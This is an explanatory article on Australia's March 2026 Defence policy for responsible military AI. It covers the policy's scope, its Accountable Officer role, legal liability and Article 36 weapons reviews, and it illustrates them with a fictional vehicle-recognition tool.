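# Australia's 2026 policy on military use of artificial intelligence

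## What Australia published in March 2026 and whom it covers

In March 2026, Australia's Department of Defence published an 11-page policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The policy sets the general conditions under which the civilian department and the Australian Defence Force (ADF), which consists of the Navy, Army and Air Force, may develop, acquire and use artificial intelligence (AI). Together they are known as "Defence".

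Armed forces now use AI for tasks ranging from scheduling repairs to choosing what to strike. By the time the policy came out, the United States had confirmed that it was using AI to identify potential targets in the Middle East war, according to The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026). Australia's civilian agencies had worked under a government-wide AI policy since September 2024. That policy excluded Defence, which the new one covers.

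The policy sets three requirements. Lawfulness means Defence must comply with Australian law and international obligations, including human rights law and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Adherence to values-based principles commits Defence to individual accountability, consideration of the effects on people, explainability, reliability and security, and design that limits unintended bias and harm. Proportionate controls are the testing, training, procedures and reviews that Defence applies to a system in proportion to the harm it could do. A program that schedules truck maintenance and a program that suggests targets must both meet all three requirements, but the targeting program should face much heavier testing. Every system also has an Accountable Officer, the official who answers for it at its current stage in the life cycle.

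The exact day of release is unclear because Defence did not date the document. The PDF was online by 16 March 2026. The earliest dated press report is Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026), from 19 March. On 25 March, The Conversation still described the policy as just released.

### Why Defence has a policy of its own

The government-wide document is the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, issued by the Digital Transformation Agency, the government's adviser on digital matters. The agency introduced it because dozens of AI projects had been under way across the federal government in 2023 with little regard to governance frameworks, as InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reported at the launch. Version 1.1 took effect on 1 September 2024 and bound all "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which are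 broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. The Department of Defence is one of them, so excluding it required an express exception. The policy "does not apply to the use of AI in the defence portfolio" (Digital Transformation Agency, 2024). The exception also covered the national intelligence community, which includes the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the Office of National Intelligence and several agencies inside the defence portfolio.

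The exception depends on which organisation runs a system, regardless of what the system does. For example, the civilian policy covers a chatbot that answers staff questions about leave if the Treasury runs it, but not if the Department of Defence does.

Version 2.0 has been in force since 15 December 2025 and keeps the exception, as the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) confirmed in January. Defence and the intelligence agencies may voluntarily adopt parts of it if they can do so without compromising national security capabilities or interests (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

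The exemption matters more now than it did in 2024 because version 2.0 imposes more requirements on civilian agencies. They must keep an internal register of in-scope AI uses, give each use an accountable owner and complete an impact assessment before deployment. They must also train all staff in the basics of AI, set up a process for AI incidents, and give staff and the public a way to report safety concerns. The first of the new mandatory requirements began on 15 June 2026 and the rest follow in December 2026. Defence's policy requires neither a register nor a public reporting channel, although Defence does have an AI register, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre*. The policy's nearest equivalent to the impact assessment is a rule that Accountable Officers must document and accept a technology's risks, limitations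 and controls.

Defence was working on a separate policy well before 2026. In December 2024, Brandon How reported in *Defence's new 'hub and spoke' AI centre* that Defence had set up a centre to coordinate its AI work, in line with a responsible AI policy that differed from that of the rest of the public service. An undated Public Service Commission page about the centre's first year, which began in July 2024, lists a "Defence Responsible Use of AI Policy" among the documents already in draft. These policies were probably earlier versions of the one Defence released, but the published version has no drafting history to confirm this.

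Several details suggest that Defence had largely finished the text in 2025. The copyright line is dated 2025, and Defence's list of related documents stops at 2024. In August 2025, the Australian Government's *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025) said that Australia was "uplifting" its governance of military AI. The submission and the policy both describe what AI can offer when "applied appropriately in concert with human judgement", and both use nearly the same sentence on the legal review of weapons.

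The policy was slightly out of date on the day it appeared. Defence says it aligned its five principles with the government-wide policy of 2024, which version 2.0 had replaced three months earlier. It also credits the government's 2019 AI ethics framework, but does not list the method for ethical AI that its own scientists published in 2021. The policy relies on the 2024 National Defence Strategy for its strategic setting, and a new strategy followed in April 2026. The new strategy commits about A$425 billion to military capability by 2035–36 and treats AI as a force multiplier in domains from undersea warfare to cyber, according to The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026). These changes do not affect the three requirements, which rest on neither the 2024 government-wide policy nor the 2024 strategy. Defence has promised to update its policy as technology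 and government policy change, but has not given a date for a review.

### The organisations inside and the one outside

The policy applies to the Department of Defence, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency, which manages the program to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Defence states that the department includes two intelligence bodies: the Defence Intelligence Organisation, which assesses foreign military developments, and the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation, which works with imagery and maps. Both belong to the national intelligence community, so without this statement a reader might assume that they were exempt here as well.

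The policy does not cover the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which collects foreign signals intelligence, protects government networks and carries out offensive cyber operations, some of them in support of the ADF. ASD sits in the defence portfolio but has been a statutory agency separate from the department since 2018. It follows its own framework, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Signals Directorate* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023), which sets out five principles that also appear on the agency's web page, *Ethical AI in ASD*. Under these principles, AI should be lawful and appropriate; enable human decision-making; be reliable and secure; be accurate and fair; and be accountable, transparent and explainable.

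ASD's Data, Technology and Infrastructure Committee makes senior decisions on technology, and its Operational Compliance Committee helps ensure that intelligence and cyber work follows the rules, including the AI framework. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security and a parliamentary committee on intelligence oversee the agency from outside. ASD gives the parliamentary committee a yearly submission on the development of its AI-based intelligence capabilities, whereas Defence's policy includes no yearly report on AI. ASD has also committed to keeping people involved in significant or difficult decisions that rely on AI.

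The two frameworks overlap a good deal but differ on transparency and the meaning of AI. ASD includes transparency among its principles but says it must balance openness against protecting sensitive matters. Defence's five principles do not include transparency. ASD also uses the term AI more loosely, in a sense that can include process automation and mathematical algorithms, while Defence uses an international definition based on inference.

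ASD's and Defence's rules each cover part of the agencies' joint work. For example, ASD foresees using AI to analyse threat data rapidly to protect ADF platforms. Suppose the captain of a warship acts on a warning from an ASD model. ASD's framework governs how the agency built and ran the model, while Defence's policy governs the captain's reliance on the warning because it extends to "any capabilities supported by AI". Defence's rules for passing a system from one Accountable Officer to the next do not cover a handover between the two agencies.

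### What counts as AI, and at what stage

Defence's requirements apply to a system's research, design, development, deployment, use and decommissioning. They cover the early stages because many of the choices that determine whether a system can be used responsibly are made long before its first use. If developers train a recognition program on pictures of military trucks and almost none of civilian ones, an operator in the field can do little to fix that. Because the requirements also cover use, they apply to systems that entered service years before 2026 and are still in use, although Defence set no date by which such systems must comply.

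Defence uses the definition of AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2023. The civilian policy also uses the OECD definition. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from the input it receives what output to produce. The output might be a prediction, a piece of text, a recommendation or a decision, and it can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

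Under the OECD definition, an AI system infers its outputs from the inputs it receives. Software that only carries out rules that people wrote in full is therefore outside the definition, or at least has a weak claim to be included. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) describes two kinds of electronic warfare system that illustrate the difference. A traditional jamming system compares the signals it picks up with a stored library and gives the response that engineers programmed for each. A "cognitive" system classifies signals it has never encountered, selects a response and improves with each encounter. The cognitive system is plainly AI under the OECD definition, while the traditional one probably is not. A system does not have to keep learning in the field to count as AI, because a model that its developers froze before delivery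 still infers outputs from inputs.

Defence makes no exceptions within that definition. The policy covers "all AI technologies and sub-technologies, including frontier models", which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It applies to fighting and to what Defence calls enabling functions, such as logistics and administration. Read literally, the phrase about capabilities supported by AI would cover an entire warship if an AI program on board planned its maintenance, though Defence is very unlikely to have meant that.

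The article in The Strategist, whose author's company works on cognitive electronic warfare, praises the inclusion of frontier models as more forward-looking than many allied policies. However, it objects that the policy is too broad in applying the same acquisition rules to a jammer that cuts a drone's control link, which has a reversible effect, as to an autonomous weapon that kills. This objection is only partly right. Under the proportionate controls requirement, Defence should test and supervise a jammer less heavily than a missile, since less can go wrong. But the five principles do not vary with risk. They require that people be able to trace how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whether it is a jammer, a missile or a stock-control program, and this is hard to do for a system that changes with every deployment.

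### The uses Defence has in view

Defence lists six kinds of use that it is "investigating":

- making sense of growing volumes of data, so that commanders and officials can decide better and sooner
- taking on dangerous, repetitive or expensive tasks, which reduces the risk to personnel and frees them for other work
- protecting Defence's systems and platforms from cyber threats
- improving logistics and maintenance in support of operations
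- processing threat data fast enough to protect forces in the field
- "trusted autonomy", which is meant to make military effects more accurate, effective, lasting and safe

Defence's list describes possibilities and names no systems or programs, though projects that would fit are easy to find. For example, The Strategist's article on the 2026 strategy mentions the Joint Air Battle Management System, which is meant to shorten the time between detecting a threat and responding to it, and Ghost Shark, an autonomous undersea vehicle.

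Most of the public argument about military AI is about two kinds of system. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends options or targets to a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The first item on Defence's list, data analysis for commanders, is decision support. "Trusted autonomy" is broad enough to include autonomous weapons, because the armed forces use "military effects" to mean the results of their actions, including destruction.

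The same component can serve in both categories. For example, a model that recognises armoured vehicles in aerial video can mark them on a screen in a headquarters for an analyst to check. The same model could trigger a strike itself if it were installed in a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Defence does not define either category in the policy and has no separate rules for either. The three requirements apply to both, with an added legal review where AI forms part of a weapon.

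Cyber Daily reported that the ADF plans to use AI to support decisions while human staff make the "final button press". That may well be the ADF's intention, but the policy does not require it. Defence requires that an identifiable official be accountable for what an AI system does and that the level of human control suit the system, so a person may be accountable for an attack without having approved the particular target.

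### The law behind the lawfulness requirement

The lawfulness of an attack involving AI depends mainly on three rules of international humanitarian law. Defence refers to that body of law in the policy but does not set out the rules. They appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Australia ratified in 1991, and they bind anyone who plans or decides on an attack, whether or not they use software.

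Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that targets are military, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful, and give effective warning where circumstances permit.

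If a decision-support system marks a warehouse as an ammunition store, the rule of distinction requires the commander to establish whether it is one. A high confidence score from the program is only evidence of that. If there are flats next door, under the rule of proportionality the commander must weigh the expected harm to the people in them against the value of destroying the ammunition. A program can estimate how many people are likely to be at home, but the law has no formula for judging whether that number is excessive. Precautions might include checking the target with another sensor, using a smaller bomb, or attacking when the flats are nearly empty.

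Australia's submission to the UN presents AI partly as a help here, because greater precision could reduce harm to civilians. An officer writing in 2026 in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, is more worried. The article describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on a target recommendation from an ally's system. The officer writes that all three rules apply to that recommendation, but that published Australian doctrine has not settled how. The March 2026 policy sets out principles and leaves the operational standard to other documents.

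### What force the policy has

The policy is departmental. Parliament did not pass it, and it is not a regulation under any Act, but much of it is worded like law. Personnel "must" seek legal advice early when AI goes into a weapon, officials "must" document the transfer of accountability, and Defence "will" apply controls according to risk. The Department of Defence calls the three requirements "obligations" on its web page.

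The force of the policy's provisions depends on their source. Some restate existing duties. International humanitarian law and the treaty duty to review new weapons would bind Australian commanders even without the policy, and Defence cannot remove those duties by amending the 11-page document. Other provisions go beyond the law, including most of the detail in the five principles and the paperwork for transferring a system between Accountable Officers. These rest on Defence's own authority, so Defence can change them when it likes.

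The policy sets no deadline and no penalty for a breach. It bans no use of AI outright, except those the law already forbids. It gives outsiders, such as a company that lost a tender or a person injured in a strike, no right to complain. The Conversation wrote that it "reads more like a statement of intent". That is a fair description of how little the policy says about enforcement, but it understates the few specific duties, which an auditor or a superior officer could check against a file.

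For Defence's own staff, the obligation to follow the policy has to come from other laws. The Public Service Act 1999 requires public servants to comply with lawful and reasonable directions from their agency, and they can be dismissed for a breach. Under the Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, a member of the ADF commits an offence by disobeying a lawful command or failing to comply with a lawful general order. Both obligations depend on a direction or an order, but Defence did not label the policy as either, and the document is unsigned. Disciplinary action over a missing record would therefore most likely require a further instruction directing particular people to follow the policy.

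The policy's coverage of contractors is unclear. It applies to the research, design and development of AI "for use by Defence", and private companies do much of that work. But it places its duties on "Defence personnel", "Defence officials" and Accountable Officers, and never mentions contractors. It also makes responsible use the responsibility of "all personnel", without defining the term. The Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, which Defence cites for the delegation of authority, generally excludes consultants and independent contractors from its definition of an official.

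The policy covers a target-recognition model that a company designs for the Army, but it places no duty on the company. Defence can impose duties through the contract by requiring test results, training records or access to the model, and an official who has to accept the system's risks in writing has good reason to ask for them. The policy does not prescribe such terms. If the contract omits them, the Accountable Officer is still accountable for the model but may have no right to see how the company built it.

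## The official who answers for each AI system

The role of Accountable Officer passes from one official to another as an AI system moves from laboratory prototype to operational use. Everyone else who works on the system remains accountable for their own part. Nobody can transfer accountability to the technology, so an official remains accountable for a decision even if the software recommended it.

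### Who can hold the role

In a footnote, the Department of Defence gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of suitable office-holders, but does not define these roles. A capability manager is usually the head of a service or group, such as the Chief of Army, who must build a capability and keep it ready for use. A capability sponsor is a senior officer who steers a project through approval and acquisition on the capability manager's behalf. A design authority controls a system's technical design and approves changes to it.

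All three examples come from the side of Defence that develops and supplies equipment, and none is an operational commander. The Chief of Army prepares soldiers and their equipment, but the Chief of Joint Operations commands most ADF operations. When a deployed unit uses a targeting tool, it is unclear whether the Accountable Officer is the capability manager in Canberra or the commander in the field. The examples suggest the capability manager. But the policy makes Accountable Officers accountable for the "use, decisions and outcomes" of AI, which seems to fit the commander better. The commander knows why the unit relied on the tool, but it is the capability manager who knows how Defence tested it. Defence would have to decide which of them is accountable for each system before deploying it.

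People also move between posts. Mark Hammond was Chief of Navy when Defence briefed the incoming government (Australian Department of Defence, *Defence FOI 1041/24/25 Document*, 2025). By July 2026 he was Chief of the Defence Force, according to an audit committee charter (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). If he had been the Accountable Officer for a naval AI system, his successor would have taken it over partway through a stage. The policy requires a record of the transfer when the Accountable Officer changes, and gives the example of a system moving from acquisition into service. The requirement most naturally covers an ordinary change of post too.

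### What the officer must record and accept

The Accountable Officer has to:

- document and accept the technology's risks, limitations and controls
- make sure that the system has a suitable control model, meaning an arrangement for how people use and control it, and that users have training to match the risk
- monitor, address and report on how Defence detects, corrects and reduces unintended bias and harm
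- explain the risks, limitations, controls and control model to the next Accountable Officer before handing over

Accepting the risk is the most demanding part of this duty. It means deciding that the system is worth having despite the danger that remains after all the controls, and putting one's name to that decision. An officer who files a test report without making this decision has only documented the risk.

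If officers can accept a risk, they should also be able to refuse it. The policy does not specify whether a refusal stops the project or whether a superior can accept the risk instead. It also has no procedure for an incoming officer who thinks the system is not ready. That officer has some protection, because the outgoing officer must explain the risks before the transfer.

*A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) presents the engineering life cycle as a way to achieve procedural accountability, which depends on whether people followed and recorded defined steps. Defence's handover records could serve that purpose, but the policy does not specify their form or where Defence should keep them.

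### Delegation and the 2013 Act

The Chief of Army cannot personally supervise every AI tool in the Army, so Accountable Officers may delegate authority and responsibilities through the chain of command, provided the delegation is recorded. They still remain accountable. Suppose the Chief lets a colonel decide which units receive a tool, and the colonel gives it to a unit with no training. The colonel answers for that decision, but the Chief remains accountable for the tool. Without this rule, a senior officer could pass responsibility for an awkward risk to someone too junior to stop the project.

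Delegations must comply with the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, which governs how Commonwealth bodies manage public money and property. The Act makes the Secretary, the department's civilian head, its "accountable authority". This title is distinct from Accountable Officer and belongs to one person for the whole department. The Secretary must maintain systems for risk oversight and internal control, and must tell the minister about significant issues. If an AI project went badly wrong, the Secretary might well have to inform the minister, whoever the Accountable Officer was.

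Section 110 of the Act, as consolidated on AustLII, lets the Secretary delegate powers under the Act to other officials in writing. The Secretary can direct how they use those powers but cannot delegate the general duties, including the duty to maintain risk systems. The policy similarly lets an official delegate work to more junior staff while remaining accountable for it.

But section 110 covers only powers under the Act and its rules, such as the power to approve spending on an image-recognition tool, and not an order to a soldier to use the tool. As the Australian Department of Defence told the incoming government, most defence activities, including operations, rest on executive power under the Constitution. The policy also requires delegations to follow "related Defence policies and doctrine", which matter far more than the Act for operational decisions.

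Section 25 of the Act also requires officials to show the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same position with the same responsibilities. According to the Australian Government Directory's *Enterprise Evaluation & Performance*, both civilians and ADF members must comply with the Act, so the duty applies to both. This gives the policy some indirect legal weight, because once Defence has made an officer responsible for accepting a system's risks, a reasonable person in that position would at least find out what those risks are.

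### One tool from research to retirement

Suppose Defence's scientists build a tool called Magpie, which finds vehicles in drone video and labels them military or civilian. The organisations in this example existed in 2025, but the tool and the figures are fictional. The choice of officers is also fictional, because the policy does not assign stages to particular posts.

During research, the Defence Science and Technology Group trains a prototype, Magpie, on daytime video from northern Australia. The Accountable Officer is the research leader, who acts as design authority. Her file records that Magpie labels 4 in 100 civilian trucks as military, that nobody has tested it in poor light, and that an analyst must check every label. She accepts those risks for trials on a range because a wrong label there hurts no one.

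**Acquisition.** The Army decides to buy a finished version from a company, and accountability passes to a capability sponsor in Army Headquarters. Before the transfer, the research leader must tell the sponsor about the truck errors, the lack of tests in poor light and the analyst's checks. Telling him only that the prototype did well in trials would not be enough. A record must show that he has taken over. An official in the Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group signs the contract under a financial delegation, but this does not make her the Accountable Officer.

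The company then retrains Magpie on its own data. In new trials, the error rate for civilian trucks falls to 2 in 100 by day but reaches 9 in 100 at dusk. The sponsor must document these results and decide whether to accept them, because the risks he heard about at the handover were the prototype's.

**Service.** The Chief of Army takes over as capability manager, and there must again be a record of the transfer. The sponsor must pass on the error rate at dusk, any limits on Defence's access to the company's data, and the control model: what the analysts see, what they must check and when they should stop using the tool. The Chief accepts Magpie for daylight use only and delegates, in writing, the analysts' training to a brigade commander. If the brigade skips the training, the brigade commander answers for that, but the Chief remains accountable for Magpie.

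A year later, the company supplies a software update that improves Magpie's results at dusk. The Accountable Officer is the same, so the rule on transfers does not require a new record. But the Chief accepted the risks of the old model, and the new one could be worse at recognising trucks with covered loads. The policy requires controls at every stage, including "ongoing assurance", so the Chief should get new test results and decide again whether to accept the risks. The policy does not spell this out or say how large an update must be to require it. If the Army instead returned Magpie to the design authority for rebuilding, the handovers there and back would each need a record.

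**Retirement.** The Army withdraws Magpie after six years. The policy covers decommissioning, so the Chief must still have controls in place. These might include removing the model from every device and preserving the test results. If another project reuses the model, that project's Accountable Officer will need the list of known faults.

Once Magpie is gone, it has no current stage and so no Accountable Officer. If a journalist then reported that it had mislabelled a bus in its third year, Defence would have to work out from old files who held the role at the time. The policy sets no period for keeping those files, although the Archives Act 1983 restricts the destruction of Commonwealth records in general.

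### Answerability, discipline and crime

If the mislabelled bus led to a strike on civilians, "accountable" could mean that an official has to explain what happened, faces military discipline, or can be convicted of a crime. The only new duties the policy creates are duties to explain.

Administrative answerability means that officials must explain their decisions to a superior, a minister or an auditor, must correct what went wrong, and may lose their jobs. Public officials were answerable in this way long before 2026. The policy adds one official who must answer for the AI system as a whole, and records of what that official knew.

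Careless officials can also breach their duties under the 2013 Act. According to the Australian Department of Finance's *General duties of officials (RMG 203)*, public servants who do so can be sanctioned under their code of conduct, while other officials face consequences under their own employment rules. Serious cases, such as fraud or corruption, can lead to civil action or prosecution. An officer who carelessly accepted the risks of an AI tool would therefore be more likely to face a workplace penalty than a court. Even a workplace penalty is uncertain. Benjamin Saunders, who studied the duty of care and diligence across Australia's public sectors, argues that the mechanisms for enforcing it are inconsistent and ineffective.

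Under the Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, an ADF member who performs a duty negligently commits an offence. This could apply to a general who accepted Magpie's risks without reading the file. A civilian in the same job would normally face only the public service rules, so the penalty for the same failure could depend on whether the Accountable Officer is an ADF member or a civilian.

Criminal liability comes from legislation, which a departmental policy cannot change. Australia's Criminal Code covers war crimes, including attacks on civilians. A commander who honestly and reasonably mistook a bus for a troop carrier because of a wrong label would generally lack the fault these crimes require, and being the Accountable Officer does not establish that fault.

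Commanders can also be liable for what their subordinates do. An officer writing in The Cove treats Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I as the legal basis for accountability when many people share in an AI-assisted strike. Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches of the law of war by people under their control and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, superiors can face criminal or disciplinary responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to conclude it was happening or about to happen, and in either case did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a military commander can be criminally liable only if they knew of the crimes or were reckless about them.

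These rules concern people who break the law, and Magpie is not a subordinate. If it produced a wrong label that misled a careful analyst and commander, there might be no breach for a superior to answer for. But failing to check targets can breach the duty to take precautions. A commander who knew that the analysts were approving labels without looking at the video, and let it continue, could be responsible under Article 86 whether or not they held the title of Accountable Officer. The sponsor who accepted the tool's risks two years earlier would normally fall outside both articles because he had no control over the analysts.

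### When many people contribute to one outcome

Many people would have contributed to the strike on the bus: those who labelled the training images, the engineers, the testers, the officials who bought the tool, the analyst and the commander. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Each person's share can be so small that no one seems responsible for the result. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) similarly describes responsibility for military AI as spread across designers, operators and policymakers. Under Defence's policy, each official answers for their own contribution, and one official also answers for the AI system as a whole.

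This works fairly well when harm appears after a handover, as long as the records are good. If the sponsor told the Chief that Magpie made errors at dusk and the Chief still allowed its use at dusk, the Chief is mainly to blame. If the sponsor knew but kept quiet, he failed in his duty to pass on the risks and remains accountable for that after leaving the post. If nobody could reasonably have found the fault, the current Accountable Officer must still explain the outcome and deal with it, but does not deserve punishment. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly holds that accountability is not confined to single moments of development or deployment.

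Accountability is harder to assign when the fault lies with a supplier. Suppose the company had trained Magpie on badly labelled images and told no one. The company is not a Defence official, so it cannot be the Accountable Officer, and Defence would have to pursue it under the contract or the general law. The officials who accepted the tool answer for how well they checked it. The Australian Department of Finance's *Duty of care and diligence* describes a similar case, in which a procurement manager reads on an activist group's blog that a supplier has seriously breached environmental rules. He should investigate in proportion to the risk, document his assessment and inform the accountable authority. A sponsor who heard a rumour about Magpie's training images should do much the same. If the company hid the problem well and the sponsor had no warning, he could have taken every reasonable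 step and still be accountable for a tool that was faulty from the start.

If a system comes from an ally, there may have been no Australian official accountable for its research or design. The first Accountable Officer in Defence would then take over the system without the risk information that an Australian predecessor would have had to provide, and the commander who has to act on its recommendation would know even less about its risks.

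An officer without technical training may also sign a risk document without understanding it. Ignorance is a poor excuse under the 2013 Act, since the Finance guidance lists failing to take reasonable steps to learn about significant issues as an example of a lack of care and diligence. A reasonable officer does not have to be a machine-learning engineer, but should know which conditions the testers left out, how often the system fails and who disagrees with the recommendation to accept it.

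She can ask those questions only if someone in Defence can answer them independently of the supplier. APLN's *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, a policy brief by Aina Turillazzi, warns that without enough in-house technical competence, auditability becomes "aspirational rather than real". The 2026 policy requires training for users but not for Accountable Officers. An independent check can partly make up for this. Australian artillery units use computers to produce firing data, but someone must verify it by hand against maps and safety limits before the unit fires, according to the Australian Army Journal article *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*. An image-recognition model has no equally simple check, though a second team could test it on video the supplier has never seen.

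The best argument for naming a single official, despite these problems, is that having none is worse. If no one holds the role, each contributor can truthfully say that someone else was responsible for the rest, and nobody has a clear duty to bring together the test results, the supplier's warnings and the complaints from users. An Accountable Officer has that duty before anything goes wrong. Chateigner also recommends named accountability roles, audits with undisclosed tests, and stricter thresholds for some deployments. After examining eight cases from 1988 to 2025, Chateigner concludes that each measure addresses a documented kind of failure but none is enough alone.

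The named official could become a scapegoat. The Army Journal article warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which operators take the blame for outcomes they did not really control. Defence's policy reduces that danger for analysts and junior soldiers by also holding a senior official accountable. But the senior official could be blamed just as unfairly if the role comes without the power to delay or withdraw a system. For example, a sponsor would be accountable in name only if they had to accept Magpie because the minister had already announced its delivery date.

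No one has to stay accountable for a system from beginning to end, either. Writing about Defence's recent reforms, Langford (2026) observes that authority now lies with several agency heads, capability executives and reporting chains, and argues that someone must remain responsible for a capability throughout its life. Researchers are working on the same problem for AI. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic edited a special issue of the Australian Army Journal on how legal responsibility can survive when decision-making becomes complex and distributed, which includes Rob McLaughlin and Conor McLaughlin's *Military AI Systems and the Design of Lifecycle-Sensitive Governance Frameworks* (2026). Defence could close much of the gap without changing its policy by having the capability manager approve every handover, starting with the one from research to acquisition. In the Magpie example, the Chief of Army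 would then have known about the untested conditions before the Army chose a supplier.

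## Legal review of weapons that use AI

Nobody in Defence can accept a weapon that international law prohibits, although an Accountable Officer can accept the risk that an AI system will make mistakes. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is meant to identify prohibited weapons before anyone uses them. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The duty applies in peacetime as well as in war.

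Each state reviews its own weapons. Some governments negotiating the protocol wanted an international body to do this, but the idea had little support, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

### What the policy adds to the treaty

In the policy, the Department of Defence restates the treaty duty and requires its staff to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" during the study, development, acquisition or adoption of AI in a weapon system. The advice must determine whether a review is necessary and at what stage or stages. The policy does not require a review of every military AI system. The lawyers may well advise that no review is necessary, for example if the AI in a missile launcher only predicts when its parts will wear out.

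Early legal review is useful because a design is cheapest to change before the weapon is built. If a lawyer points out at the start that operators must be able to call off an attack, the engineers can include a radio link. A review that begins a month before the weapon enters service may leave Defence to choose between an expensive redesign and severe limits on the weapon's use.

Defence had a similar rule years earlier. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction* (2020), which the Secretary and the Chief of the Defence Force signed, required personnel to involve Defence's lawyers at every formal decision gate whenever they studied, developed or obtained "new or materially modified" weapons, means or methods of warfare. The rule also bound contractors whose contracts included it. A new or materially modified weapon had to pass a legal review before it entered service.

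The 2026 policy has no rule on modified weapons and no deadline for finishing a review. The 2020 instruction's stated period of effect ended in July 2023, and the policy mentions neither the instruction nor a successor.

The policy's summary of Article 36 is also slightly inaccurate. It says a review is meant to ensure that a weapon's use is lawful in "some, or all circumstances", whereas the treaty requires states to determine whether its use would be prohibited in some or all circumstances. Read literally, the policy would allow a weapon that is lawful only in open desert to pass outright, while the treaty would also require reviewers to work out where it would be unlawful. Defence's lawyers do attach conditions to approvals, so this is probably loose drafting.

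More importantly, the instruction to seek early advice covers only AI "in a weapon system". Headquarters software that recommends targets is not obviously part of a weapon system, although it may still need a review under the treaty. Staff who buy such software have only the policy's general rule that they must consider any legal obligations that may apply.

### How an Australian review runs

Defence's lawyers work from an internal guide, revised in 2024. Colonel Damian Copeland, then the ADF's director of operations and international law, described it in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). The first part covers definitions, the process and responsibilities. The second explains the standard legal analysis to the legal officers who conduct the reviews. The third adds a further analysis for new technology, including autonomous weapons. Defence planned to trial this further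 analysis for 12 to 24 months. The trial should have ended by about March 2026, when the policy came out, but the policy does not mention it.

Article 36 does not specify who must conduct a review. According to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), some states have standing committees, and others could leave the review to a single official. Reviewers need to know all the relevant international law and understand the weapon well enough to judge the evidence. That evidence can include technical specifications, test results, computer modelling, and studies of the weapon's effects on health and the environment. For an AI system, it also includes information about how the developers trained the system. Lawyers therefore have to work closely with engineers and other specialists. Buchan accepts that a commander with a legal adviser could review a simple weapon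 in the field, but doubts that the two would have the technical knowledge to review one that uses AI.

Copeland describes four steps in a traditional review:

1. Decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare under the state's own definition.
2. Check whether a treaty or other rule specifically prohibits or restricts it, as with poison gas, blinding lasers and cluster munitions.
3. Check it against the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects.
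4. Apply national policy, which can be stricter than the law.

Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, and leave aside how someone might misuse it.

An autonomous weapon could pass all four steps and still be dangerous to civilians. No treaty specifically bans such weapons, and their warheads are often ordinary. A traditional review normally leaves distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander, because a person chooses the target of a weapon such as a rifle. An autonomous weapon's software makes part of that choice, so Copeland proposes a "functional review" of whether the software can do this lawfully.

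In a functional review, lawyers identify which rules govern each targeting function and how well the system must perform to comply with them. They obtain the system's performance data, assess the legal risk in each setting where the ADF expects to use it, and determine how much human control it needs. Testers run the system through realistic scenarios that vary in terrain, weather and tactical situation. The lawyers may find that it can perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another.

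The functional review also lets a state consider its own AI policy, including explainability and reliability. Defence could therefore check a weapon against its five principles during the legal review. Buchan reads the treaty more narrowly and argues that Article 36 requires no ethical or policy assessment. A state may still do more than the treaty requires. Reviewers should record which objections are legal, because a minister can waive a policy but not international law.

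Lawyers disagree about whether reviewers must also apply the Martens Clause, which says that where treaties do not cover a case, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people. If the clause is a separate legal test, a weapon that kills people without a human decision might fail it. Buchan argues that states have not treated it as a separate test, and that it only helps lawyers interpret other rules. On that view, public revulsion at autonomous killing is a reason to negotiate a treaty but does not make a weapon fail its review.

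A review can end in approval, refusal or approval with conditions. The Australian guide, as Buchan quotes it, lets reviewers find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately in rough conditions. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions for its use. The armed forces would then write those conditions into the weapon's operating procedures or the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when they may use force.

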